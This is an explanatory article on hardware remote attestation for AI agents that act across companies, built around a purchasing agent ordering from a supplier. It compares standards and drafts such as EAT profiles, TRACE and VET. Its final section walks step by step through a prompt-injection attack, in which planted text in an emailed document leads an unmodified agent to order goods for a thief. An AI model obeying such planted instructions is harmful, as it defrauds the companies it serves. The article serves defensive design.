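# Remote attestation for AI agents acting across organisations, and when to require it

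## What remote attestation is and when an agent's action crosses domains

Remote attestation is a way for one computer to prove to another, over a network, what software it is running. The proof is a report signed with a key held in hardware, where the software being examined cannot reach it. The technique is much older than AI agents, and the security chips most closely associated with it first shipped in 2003. Companies use it to keep tampered machines off their networks and to decide whether a distant server may receive confidential data. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a bank whose back-end system refuses to transact with any machine not known to be in a good state. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet protocols, published the document in January 2023.

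With AI agents, many more companies face the bank's problem. An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it plan, call tools and act in repeated steps. When one company's agent sends a request to another company's systems, the receiving company usually checks a key or token and then carries out the request. It could also demand proof of what software sent the request.

Suppose a manufacturer uses a purchasing agent for routine orders of parts from a supplier. The agent sends price queries to the supplier's ordering system all day, places orders less often, and very rarely sends a change of bank details, which gives the supplier a new account for paying the manufacturer's refunds and credits. A bogus price query does the supplier almost no harm, while a bogus order loses it some stock and causes a dispute. A bogus change of bank details sends money to a thief, and neither company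 may notice for weeks.

This is only slightly ahead of current practice. Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

### An agent and the machines it runs on

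An agent repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the outcome. The model does the planning, but it only produces output, mostly text. A separate program, the harness, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back to the model as input. The harness can also include checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person's approval. Reid and colleagues distinguish the harness from a "scaffold", the extra software that gives the model its tools and memory. Since both are ordinary software around the model, "harness" can refer to both.

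These parts often run in different places, under different companies:

- The model usually runs in its provider's data centre, and the harness reaches it over the internet.
- The harness may run on a company server or an employee's laptop. It may also run at a firm that hosts agents for its customers, through a product such as Amazon Bedrock Agents or Microsoft Copilot Studio.
- The tools may belong to third parties. Reid and colleagues describe community-run servers that offer market data, translation or the text of regulations, and whose operators do not know which agents will connect.

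In the purchasing example, suppose the harness runs on the buyer's server, the model runs at an outside provider, and a currency-conversion tool runs at a third company. Machines at three companies are then involved in every order, but the supplier receives messages only from the buyer's server.

Attestation describes the software on a particular machine, but the agent is spread across several. The buyer could attest its server and still give the supplier no evidence about the model. Attestation can cover every part when they all run together on protected hardware. For example, *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents *Omega*, a system that measures the agent's code, its orchestrating software, the models and the user's inputs. Most agents do not run that way, so a company that demands attestation has to specify which parts it wants evidence about.

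### Trust domains and what the other side can know

A trust domain is a set of systems under one administration, with one set of rules and keys. (Intel also uses "trust domain" for a type of protected virtual machine, which is an unrelated sense.) *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft framework for authenticating agents, gives each agent an identifier that is unique within its trust domain. An action is cross-domain when an agent run in one trust domain asks a system in another to carry it out. All three of the purchasing agent's requests qualify, including the harmless price query.

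A trust domain's boundary depends on who administers the systems, not necessarily on which company owns them. Two subsidiaries of the same group are separate trust domains if they have separate administrators and keys. A company's agent that runs on rented cloud servers and updates the company's own database may stay within a single trust domain.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) points out that existing authorisation mechanisms were designed for a single trust domain and a small number of handovers. When a buyer's agent acts across the boundary between companies, the supplier cannot inspect the agent, its configuration or its current state, and each company's logs and monitoring cover only its own systems. Once a company has committed to an action across the boundary, it also cannot undo that action alone. It has to rely on the other side's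 cooperation, a contract or a court, all of which are slow.

How much the receiving side can know depends on the rules the two sides share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents.

**Singular governance.** One organisation deploys every agent and sets all the rules. Trust is based on provenance, since the people who run the receiving system can find out who built the calling agent, open its configuration and read its logs. Attestation can still be useful, for instance to detect tampering with a server after installation, but the organisation has many other ways to check its own systems.

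Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept common rules, either by mutual agreement or because a platform requires them for entry. The rules can specify how participants must configure their agents and who pays when something goes wrong. The purchasing example belongs in this tier because the two companies trade under a standing agreement. The supplier knows what the buyer has promised but cannot see whether the buyer is keeping that promise today. Reid and colleagues suggest shared identity systems and logs in which each participant signs the record of its own agents' actions. They add that a signature proves only that the participant has committed to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. Attestation would supply evidence about the buyer's software that does not depend on the buyer's word.

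In **open environments**, the agents share no authority and no agreement. The receiving side may not know which company an agent belongs to, or even whether the caller is an agent. Reid and colleagues advise treating every such counterparty as potentially hostile, however cooperative it looks at first. Attestation helps only partly here. The supplier could learn that a stranger's machine runs a program with a certain fingerprint, but it would have no agreed list of acceptable fingerprints to compare it with, and perhaps nobody to hold responsible if something went wrong. Reid and colleagues note that the cryptographic standards exist, but there is no widely trusted public infrastructure for issuing and checking such claims.

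An organisation changes tiers through its own deployment decisions. A supplier that opens its ordering system to any agent on the internet has entered an open environment, even if most callers are long-standing customers with contracts.

### How hardware can vouch for software

Remote attestation relies on hash functions. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing even one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file. A hash can therefore be used to identify a file. A measurement is the hash of software or data as the machine loads it, and a reference value is the hash that the checking side expects. If the two match, the machine loaded the expected version.

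A malicious program that measures itself can report any hash its author likes, so computers measure in layers, with each layer hashing the next before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. The kernel can then measure an application such as an agent's harness.

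Engineers call the bottom layer the root of trust, or a hardware root of trust when it is built into the hardware. Nothing measures this layer, so the checking side has to accept it on the manufacturer's assurance. Attestation therefore moves trust from the company that operates the machine to the company that made it.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that records what a computer loaded at boot. As Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, explains, the chip has a set of registers that hold only hashes and that software can extend but not overwrite. When a layer reports a new measurement *m*, the chip combines it with the register's old value *r* and hashes the pair:

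$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values end to end. After three measurements from a starting value of zero, the register holds $H(H(H(0 \| m_1) \| m_2) \| m_3)$. The result depends on every measurement and on their order. If a bootloader has been tampered with, the layer beneath records its hash as $m_2$ before it runs, and nothing the bootloader does afterwards can restore the value a clean boot would have produced.

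The chip then signs the register values with a key that never leaves the chip, and the signed values are called a quote. A certificate from the manufacturer establishes that the chip is genuine. The key that signs quotes can sign nothing else, so an attacker who controls the computer cannot write a false quote and have the chip sign it.

This design has two limits. The TPM does not collect measurements itself and depends on other components to supply them, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. The guarantee Wisehart describes also covers only the boot process, and he leaves later attacks to other security software. If a purchasing agent's instructions change after its server has booted, the boot record will not show the change.

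A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that hardware shields from the rest of the computer and from the computer's operator. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a TEE guarantees that nobody outside can alter the code inside or read the data while the code works on it. A TEE also supports attestation. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the hardware hashes the program on loading, places the hash in a document, and signs the document with a key whose certificate leads back to the platform's maker. That maker is Intel for TDX virtual machines and Amazon for Nitro Enclaves.

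A TEE is attractive for requests between companies because it is designed to keep out the buyer's own administrators and intruders with administrator powers, both of whom worry the supplier. It also reduces what the supplier has to check, since the evidence can cover one protected program and its surroundings rather than everything an ordinary server loads.

### The attester, the verifier and the relying party

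Birkholz and colleagues divide attestation among three roles. The attester is the machine that produces the signed measurements, called evidence. The verifier is the service that checks this evidence against reference values and issues a signed judgement, called an attestation result. The relying party acts on that result. In the purchasing example, the buyer's server is the attester and the supplier's ordering system is the relying party. The supplier could run the verifier itself or pay an outside firm to run it.

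Because the verifier is separate from the relying party, the supplier's ordering system does not have to parse evidence, whose format varies from one chip maker to another. The two also apply different policies. The verifier's policy covers the evidence, such as whether the signature is good and whether the measurements match, while the relying party's policy covers what to do with the verifier's answer. The supplier can therefore accept an order from a server with an outdated harness but refuse a change of bank details from the same server. Birkholz and colleagues write that "Trust is a choice one makes about another system", while trustworthiness is a quality of that system which can inform the choice.

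One of their use cases resembles agents acting across domains. An operator of a power grid or a chemical plant might accept commands only from devices and applications that pass attestation, because a command from a compromised one could do physical damage. They let the operator decide which commands justify requiring attestation.

### Identity, delegation, authorisation and attestation

Attestation covers only one of the things a supplier may want to know about a request, and people can easily mistake it for evidence of the others.

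| Question | Name | Usual means | For a change of bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is calling? | Identity | A certificate or token tied to a key | The caller is the buyer's purchasing agent |
| Who sent the caller? | Delegation | A signed grant of limited authority | The buyer's finance manager gave the agent this task |
| What may the caller do? | Authorisation | The receiving side's access rules | The supplier lets this account change bank details |
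| What software is calling? | Attestation | A hardware-signed report of measurements | The buyer's server runs the approved harness |

A request can pass any of these checks and fail another. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) observes that an agent can present a valid identity credential while running a compromised model. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated attacks between two organisations, using five models as agents and adding checks one kind at a time. When an attacker swapped the approved model for another, the agent's key and certificate stayed the same, and without a check on the model the simulated defences stopped none of the attempts. Attackers who rewrote the agent's standing instructions failed 27% of the time, and only because the model sometimes refused to comply. Once the system compared the running model and a hash of the instructions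 with the approved versions, it stopped every attempt of both kinds.

The perfect scores deserve little weight because the comparison ran inside the same program as the simulated agent, with no hardware and no signed report, so a mismatch was bound to show. The zero is more informative, because checks on a caller's identity cannot detect a change in the agent making the call.

An agent can also pass attestation and still exceed its authority. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent with a spending limit of $20,000. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, its owner realises the limit was a mistake and lowers it to $10,000. The agent looked up its authority only once, at the start, and commits to a figure above the new limit. Attestation would not have detected this failure of authorisation, because the server was running exactly the software that the buyer had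 installed, including the fault.

An agent may be genuine and unmodified, and the supplier's rules may allow the buyer's account to change bank details, even though nobody at the buyer delegated that task to the agent. This is harder to detect in longer chains, where an agent may pass part of its job to another agent at another company. Standards are still being developed. Reece's document states the problem and its requirements, and *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), by Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST, was a draft concept paper in February 2026.

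Some of the confusion comes from the different uses of the word "attestation". Reid and colleagues apply it to any verifiable claim about an agent, a tool or a piece of content. An early draft of the IETF's *WIMSE Architecture* (2025), which deals with identity for software services, defined it as the way a task verifies the identity of another workload, with a note to align the definition with the IETF's own work on remote attestation. Nguyen and Husain use it for their software comparisons. Other authors use it when a third party signs a statement that something is true, such as that the buyer holds a valid import licence. "Signed statement of fact" is a clearer name for this. The supplier may well want one, but would learn nothing from it about the software on the buyer's server.

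## Choosing what the agent's operator must prove

Before demanding attestation, the supplier has to decide what the evidence should show. Hardware can only sign hashes, not a statement that the buyer's agent is trustworthy, and the hashes help the supplier only if someone publishes the reference values and keeps them current. This upkeep is a large part of why some claims about an agent are much easier to demand than others.

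### Five claims, from the hardware up

The buyer could prove up to five things about a request. The table starts with the hardware because the other claims depend on it. Claims about the model and the settings also depend on the harness, because a model hash is weak evidence if an unknown harness reported it.

| Claim | Measurement | Who publishes the reference value | Attack it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
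| The hardware is genuine | A signature whose certificate leads back to the chip maker | The chip maker | Someone imitates a TEE in ordinary software and signs false evidence |
| The harness is an approved version | A hash of the harness code as the TEE loaded it | The harness vendor, or the buyer if it wrote its own | Someone alters the harness so that it skips an approval step or changes an account number |
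| The model is an approved version | A hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced | The model's developer | Someone swaps in a cheaper or sabotaged model |
| The agreed tool permissions and guardrail settings are in force | A hash of the configuration, including standing instructions | The buyer, after agreeing the settings with the supplier | An insider raises the spending limit or turns off a check |
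| The request came from that environment | The public half of a key created inside the TEE, which also signs the request | Nobody, since the TEE creates the key itself | An attacker attaches a healthy machine's evidence to a request from another machine |

The hardware claim is the easiest to check, since a few chip makers publish certificates that everyone can use. But it proves very little alone, because an attacker can rent a genuine TEE from a cloud company and run malicious software in it.

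The value of checking the harness's hash depends largely on who publishes it. If a vendor sells one harness to hundreds of companies, the supplier can check all of them against a single value, perhaps after paying someone to review the code. If the buyer wrote the harness, a match shows only that the server runs what the buyer intended. The check can therefore catch an intruder who tampers with the server, but not carelessness in the buyer's own code. Even if the code has been reviewed, the hash only identifies the software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) points out that an approved application with a function for exporting secrets still has that function after attestation.

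Developers often split a large model into many files, so two honest parties checking the model claim can compute different hashes for the same model if they combine the files differently. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) therefore includes a field for the hashing method, with three choices: hash a single file, join the files in filename order and hash the result, or hash a list of the separate files' hashes. Tsyrulnikov also notes that a matching hash does not show that the model is correct, unbiased or safe.

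The settings are probably closest to what the supplier cares about, since they include the spending limit and the list of tools. But a hash of the settings file shows only that the file was present. The harness code determines whether the harness applies those settings, so a supplier that requires proof of the settings must also require proof of the harness code.

All the other claims are almost useless to the supplier unless the evidence is linked to the request. Without that link, as Tsyrulnikov describes, an attacker can present output signed by one program with attestation evidence from another. To prevent this, he proposes creating the signing key inside the TEE at startup and putting its public half in the evidence.

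A buyer could prove all five claims and still send a harmful request, for example because the model read a web page containing planted instructions. The supplier should consider this when choosing which claims to require.

### A draft token format for agents

A supplier with many customers needs them to present their evidence in a common format. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues), which the IETF published as a Proposed Standard in April 2025, defines a general format for a signed set of claims about a device or other entity. It has no claims specific to AI models. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes adding thirteen claims, two of which are for telephone networks.

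Only three of the thirteen claims are always hashes. They cover the model's weights and architecture, its computational graph (the sequence of operations it performs), and the "input policy", which the draft defines as constraints on the input context in which the agent may operate. Most of the other claims are text, numbers or lists, such as the model's name, its training dataset, the agent's owner, how long the agent retains data, and the addresses of the services it may call.

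The list of allowed services could be useful to the supplier. If it includes the address for placing orders but not the one for changing bank details, the supplier can refuse any request from the agent to change bank details. However, the list only shows what the agent is permitted to do, so the supplier also has to know that the harness enforces it. The draft's sample tokens identify the agent software only by name and version, so a hash of its code has to come from the TEE's launch measurement.

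The training claims are weaker still. No measurement on the buyer's server can establish which data a developer used months earlier, so the supplier gets only a signed statement inside an attestation token. The profile also leaves prompts and tools to possible future work. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, attackers rewrote the agent's standing instructions. Such a change could leave all thirteen claims unchanged, unless the buyer counts the instructions as part of its input policy.

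Messous and colleagues offer a reasonable solution to the problem of several owners, in which one token can contain others, each signed by a different party. For the purchasing agent, the outer token would describe the machine, with a token for the protected environment inside it, then one for the agent, and then one for each model. A lead verifier checks the hardware signature and passes each inner part to a specialised verifier that has the relevant owner's keys. The buyer's currency-conversion tool appears in this structure only as an address on the allowed list.

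If any part fails, the verifier must reject the whole token, unless the deployment's policy explicitly tolerates partial trust. This is a sound default, but it means rejecting some honest requests. If a token has five parts, and the verifier holds a current reference value for each part 99% of the time, about 1 in 20 honest requests will fail, assuming the lapses are independent.

Messous and colleagues are also unclear about who vouches for the model. They want the protected layer beneath the agent to report the model hash, so that the agent does not vouch for itself. But in their diagram of a token with several owners, the AI operator signs the part containing that hash. If the operator keeps its signing key outside the TEE, its administrators can sign any hash they like, and the supplier must again take the buyer's word.

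The sample tokens include a nonce, so a verifier can detect old evidence, but nothing in them ties a token to a particular request. The supplier would need to establish that link separately.

A supplier that adopted the profile today would be building on an unfinished document. The profile is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and it has no formal standing there. The latest version appears to be the second, dated 23 February 2026, which expired on 27 August.

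### Rival drafts

Several other individual drafts overlap with this one, and none is a standard either. An older proposal, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, covered what an agent can do and has expired. Messous and colleagues say their own claims are measurable, while the capabilities in that proposal are abstract. That seems only partly right, because many of their claims are plain text.

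McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, would fit more easily into what companies already run. OAuth is a widely used protocol for issuing access tokens to software, and his draft adds an identifier for the individual agent, and optionally its model and runtime, to the information the token-issuing server receives. It sorts the evidence by who stands behind it:

- The agent's platform vouches for its own agents, on the basis of its internal records.
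- The platform adds evidence from a TEE.
- A party separate from the platform's operator vouches for the agent.

The draft forbids presenting a platform's claims about itself as either of the stronger kinds of attestation. A supplier could usefully copy this rule into its contracts, since "attested agent" could otherwise mean any of these kinds. However, the model claim names the primary model configured for the agent, and it stays valid even if the agent routes particular operations to other models. The draft also leaves tool permissions to other specifications, and by default the token-issuing server does not pass the hardware evidence on to the supplier's system.

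A buyer may not want to reveal its configuration. Damodaran (2026), in *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity*, proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without disclosing the data behind it, for example that the hash of the agent's configuration matches an enrolled value. According to the paper's introduction, the protocol can prove that an agent is running an authorised model, but the threat model lists replacement of the weights after enrolment among the things the protocol does not detect. The supplier would therefore need other evidence that the enrolled model is still in use.

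Other proposals concentrate on individual events. Tsyrulnikov's receipt covers one call to a model and contains hashes of the weights, the request and the response. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) sketches how to link hardware evidence to a signed record of an agent's action, including the authority for it and its outcome. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) defines signed records of whole conversations and tool calls. After a disputed order, these records would help the supplier reconstruct what happened. The Messous profile focuses more on what the agent is, so a supplier could reasonably want both kinds of evidence.

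### TRACE and the companies behind it

Large companies have backed a separate format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence). OPAQUE (2026), which sells software for running AI on protected hardware, announced on 25 August that it had contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation. A TRACE record binds together the hardware environment, the software that ran, the policies that governed it, the classification of the data and the tools the agent invoked.

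According to Infosecurity Magazine, TRACE reuses the claim format from EAT, the roles of attester, verifier and relying party from the IETF's attestation architecture, and the method of anchoring records in a public ledger from SCITT, another IETF effort. TRACE covers more of the agent than the Messous profile does because it includes tool use.

A signed record covers only what the signing software observed and wrote down. Tsyrulnikov warned of this limit in his own receipts, and it applies equally to TRACE. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, therefore overstated the case when he said companies could use TRACE to "prove what [their agents] actually did". If a harness leaves out a tool call, the record will be incomplete but still have a valid signature, so the supplier has to trust the harness code before it can trust the record.

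The timing of the evidence also matters. *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the software package's own page, describes evidence that an agent "ran under a specific policy". A record of a completed run suits an audit or a dispute. But a supplier asked to change bank details needs evidence before it acts, so the buyer would have to produce a record of the agent's work up to the request and tie it to that request.

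OPAQUE, AMD, Intel and Microsoft have a clear commercial interest in TRACE, because they would all gain if business partners began to demand hardware evidence from each other. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, leads the work with Fulkerson and the company's technology chief. The founding collaborators include AMD and Intel, which make processors with TEEs; Microsoft, which rents such machines to cloud customers; and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. The companies' announcement is weak evidence that a supplier needs TRACE, although their commercial interest does not make the format bad, and they know the hardware better than almost anyone.

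There is little evidence yet of how widely companies use TRACE. OPAQUE reports 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks, but download counts include automated installations and do not show that any company has accepted or refused a request because of a TRACE record. The package page describes version 0.1 as a developer preview that may change incompatibly. OPAQUE's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine corrected its article after learning that OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

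### When the model sits behind a provider's API

The purchasing agent's harness calls its model through the provider's API. If the provider keeps the weights secret, the buyer cannot hash them, whichever of the formats above is used.

Messous and colleagues suggest that the token include the model's identifier, which the verifier can match against an endorsement, a signed statement from the provider. They do not specify what the endorsement should contain. At best, the provider confirms that it serves a certain model under a certain name. This adds almost no work per request, since one signature could cover a model version for months. But an endorsement alone does not show that the buyer's agent used that model for this order, or that the harness passed on the model's reply unaltered.

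In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) address that gap. They assume that the agent's host may be malicious and that the model provider is honest. In their system, VET, an Agent Identity Document lists the agent's model and tools, the address of each service, and how to verify each one. For a model behind an API, it also contains hashes of the code that builds requests and the code that reads replies. A hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identity.

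The main form of evidence is a "Web Proof". When a harness calls a model provider, the two communicate over TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. The harness's operator can save the conversation and show it to the supplier, but the operator could equally have typed the model's half. A Web Proof prevents this by involving a third party, the notary:

1. The harness and the notary jointly open the encrypted connection to the provider, in such a way that neither can complete the session alone.
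2. The harness sends its prompt and receives the reply. The notary never sees the plain text.
3. The notary signs a cryptographic commitment to the conversation.
4. The harness discloses chosen parts to the verifier and hides others, such as the buyer's API key.
5. The verifier checks those parts against the notary's signature and the provider's public key, and confirms that the request and reply fit the code named in the identity document.

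The main attraction of this method is that the provider does not have to change anything. Grigor and colleagues compared it with a TEE proxy, a relay on protected hardware that forwards the conversation and attests to it. The proxy is faster, but it handles the conversation in plain text, so the buyer has to trust the TEE to keep its prompts and API key secret. The table gives mean times in seconds per message, for requests of 500 bytes and replies of about a kilobyte.

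| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Grigor and colleagues report that the slowdown is typically less than threefold. Claude Haiku 4.5's average over a 32-message session was below that level, but by the 32nd message, four of the five models took more than three times as long as a direct call, and Ministral 3B took almost eight times as long. The delay grows because the harness resends the entire conversation with each message, and the notary's work depends on the amount of text. Grigor and colleagues suggest periodically summarising older messages to keep the text short.

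Size limits may be the bigger problem for a working agent. The public notary in the tests allowed 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, and the researchers' own notaries allowed 64. A purchasing agent that sends a parts catalogue with each prompt could exceed either limit.

The demonstration used a trading agent called VeriTrade. It fetched public market data through a TEE proxy and used Web Proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, because those calls contained a secret key and possibly private prompts. Over 20 runs of each setup, a trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through a TEE proxy. The buyer could do the same, using a TEE proxy for the currency-conversion tool and Web Proofs for the model.

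The delay is tolerable for a request that already takes a few seconds, but the gaps in what VET proves matter more. The host can reuse an old proof because the scheme doesn't check that proofs are fresh. It can also suppress unfavourable results, so a dishonest buyer could ask the model ten times and present only the answer it wanted. A stolen notary key would let someone forge conversations.

Like an endorsement, VET relies on the provider's word about which model ran, because neither method lets the supplier check the weights. A Web Proof adds evidence that a particular reply came from the provider's server, which is useful mainly when the supplier has no evidence about the harness. If the buyer already runs an approved harness in a TEE, and the harness code checks the provider's certificate and passes on replies unaltered, the supplier can conclude much the same without a notary. For such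 a buyer, an endorsement plus an attested harness seems the better choice.

Evidence about the weights themselves requires the provider's cooperation. The provider could run its model in a TEE and issue receipts like Tsyrulnikov's, but Grigor and colleagues consider such changes typically infeasible for large services. The provider could instead let the buyer run the confidential weights on the buyer's own protected hardware. Siddique's Agentic AI Foundation article describes a proposed format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The model's builder and the custodian of its decryption key sign a list of approved serving software, and a key service unlocks the weights only for software on the list. In Siddique's test, the service released the key for an approved measurement and refused to release it for a changed one. The test used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it checked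 the decision rule but not the hardware.

Purely mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given output would remove the need to trust the provider or the hardware, but they are far too slow. Grigor and colleagues cite a proof time of about 15 seconds for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than a modern language model.

### The whole agent or a small gateway

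The supplier wants to avoid shipping goods for a bogus order or paying a thief, and it may not need to know which model the buyer uses. Instead of attesting the agent, the buyer can attest a gateway, a small program that all the agent's requests to the supplier must pass through. The gateway runs in a TEE, checks each request against fixed rules and signs the ones that comply. The supplier refuses any request without the gateway's signature.

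Some of the drafts contain pieces of this design. Damodaran's includes an "Edge Proxy" that attests on behalf of devices without security hardware. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) defines a checkpoint that can allow a high-risk agent action, allow it with sign-off, or deny it, with each decision bound to that exact action.

For the change of bank details, the buyer could give its gateway a rule that two named finance employees must sign the new account number on their own devices. Here is what each approach would prove for the three kinds of request:

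| Request | Attesting the whole agent | Attesting only the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Price query | An approved agent sent the query | The query came through the buyer's gateway and within the agreed rate |
| Order | An approved agent, with the agreed settings, sent the order | The part is on the agreed list, and the price is below the limit |
| Change of bank details | An approved agent sent the change, possibly after reading a forged email | The gateway found two valid employee signatures on this account number |

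For the bank details, the gateway's evidence is clearly better. A thief who controlled the agent completely, through a swapped model, rewritten instructions or a forged email, would still lack the two signatures. Evidence about the whole agent would rule out a swapped model, and rewritten instructions if it covered them, but not a forged email.

The gateway is also much easier to keep current. Suppose the buyer releases a new harness every two weeks, edits its instructions or tool list weekly and changes model version four times a year. Whole-agent attestation would then need 82 new reference values a year, while a gateway with two software releases and four rule changes would need 6. A supplier with 200 such customers would handle 16,400 changes a year with whole-agent attestation and 1,200 with gateways. If all the customers used the same gateway product, they would share its two software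 releases, and the total would fall to about 800.

These rates are invented, but the gap should remain even if they change a fair amount. An agent's harness also depends on many software libraries, and a patch to any measured library changes the hash. The buyer will want to install security patches at once. A supplier that receives dozens of new hashes a day will probably start approving them without looking, and the hashes will then protect it only against changes the buyer did not announce.

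A gateway enforces only the rules someone has written, so a thief who controls the agent can still place many orders just below the price limit. The buyer can add a limit on the weekly total, but then the gateway must store past orders, and each addition makes it larger and harder to review. The gateway also needs trustworthy inputs. If the agent can fill in the field that records a manager's approval of a change, attesting the gateway does not prove that a manager approved it.

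The supplier could also do some of the checking itself. If it knows the two finance employees' public keys, it can verify their signatures without attestation. The gateway is more useful when a check relies on information the buyer will not share, such as its departmental budgets or staff directory. The supplier then learns that an approved program performed the check, without seeing the data.

Whole-agent attestation makes more sense when the supplier is sending something sensitive to the agent. Suppose the supplier offers the buyer a confidential price list on condition that the agent deletes it after each session. A gateway that checks outgoing requests cannot control what the harness stores or forwards to the model provider, so the supplier needs evidence about the harness, its retention settings, and every other machine that will receive the list. If the model runs at an outside provider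 that does not attest its servers, the supplier must rely on the provider's promise or withhold the list.

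## What a valid attestation leaves unproved

Even if the buyer runs the whole agent, including the model, on protected hardware and proves all five claims for every order, a thief can still get a fraudulent order out of the agent without changing any of the software.

### A fraudulent order from an unmodified agent

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. It works because the model receives its owner's instructions and its working material as one stream of text. As Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, point out, language models do not inherently distinguish between the two. An attack on the purchasing agent might go like this:

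1. The thief emails the buyer's purchasing department a document that looks like a routine warehouse notice. Part of the text tells the agent to order 40 motors urgently, for delivery to a new address.
2. The harness passes the document to the model with the rest of the day's mail.
3. The model treats the text as a genuine instruction and outputs an order.
4. The harness finds the motors on its list of permitted parts and the price below its limit, so it signs the order with the key inside the TEE.
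5. The supplier's verifier finds a genuine chip, the approved harness, model and settings, and a matching key. The supplier ships 40 motors to the thief.

The thief adds one document to the mail and leaves the agent's standing instructions alone, because changing them would change a known hash. Every measurement is still correct, since the agent is running exactly what both companies approved. Measuring again at step 4 would give the same hashes, so more frequent attestation wouldn't help.

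The buyer could also measure incoming documents, as the Omega system does with users' inputs. But nobody can publish a reference value for a document that hasn't arrived, so the supplier would have nothing to compare the hash with. The hash might still help establish, in a dispute, which document led to the order.

An agent can also go wrong even when no thief is involved. It may misread its task and order 40 crates of motors when a colleague wanted 40 motors. It may also pursue the wrong aim, as an agent told never to let the production line stop could do by ordering several years' stock. The supplier would receive the same valid evidence in each case.

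### Behaviour, authority, inputs and settings

The order for the motors exposes four gaps, which need different remedies.

Attestation identifies a program, but the supplier cares about how it will behave. For simple software, a reviewer can often read the code and predict what it will do with a given input. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, because the same weights can produce an honest order or a fraudulent one depending on the text they receive.

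A valid attestation also doesn't prove that the agent's principal, the person or company it acts for, approved a particular order. Nobody at the buyer wanted these motors, but checks on identity and permissions still succeed because the order comes from what Li and colleagues call a "hijacked authorized agent", with real credentials and standing permission to order parts. A named employee's signature on the order would prove that approval.

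The agent's inputs may also be false, even if they contain no instructions. If someone alters the buyer's stock database to show no motors left, even an agent that reasons perfectly and has full authority will order motors that nobody needs. The remedy has to come from the source of the data, perhaps as a signed statement of fact from the warehouse.

Finally, the approved settings may have been unsafe from the start. In the example, they let the agent choose a new delivery address without anyone's consent, and a matching hash confirms only that the agent has these unsafe settings.

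Attestation can help most with this last gap, once someone has fixed the settings. If the companies had agreed to ship goods only to registered addresses, the harness would have blocked the thief's order, and attestation would have given the supplier evidence that the rule was in force. So the value of the attestation depends heavily on the quality of the rules it covers.

### Attesting properties instead of code

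Researchers have complained about the gap between code and behaviour for more than twenty years. Haldar, Chandra and Franz argued in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004) that the party checking an attestation wants assurance about behaviour but learns only which file is running, so it has to trust the vendor's claims about what that file does. They also noted that users install patches in many combinations, so the number of legitimate versions grows exponentially with the number of patches. Ten optional patches allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of one program, even if the order of installation makes no difference.

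Their alternative relies on a trusted virtual machine, meaning a program that runs other programs, as Java's does. The checking side first verifies the virtual machine's hash in the ordinary way. It then sends a small test or monitoring program, which the virtual machine runs against the application before returning a signed result. Any application with the required properties is acceptable, whoever wrote it.

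Haldar and colleagues built a Java prototype and tried it on a file-sharing network in which participants could easily lie to each other. The monitoring program checked that each machine announced its own network address and that any file it offered was really on its disk. Exchanging 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks. In a second application, a project searching for large prime numbers tested volunteers' computers for speed and numerical accuracy before giving them work. The prototype had no trusted hardware, so its signatures depended on the operating system.

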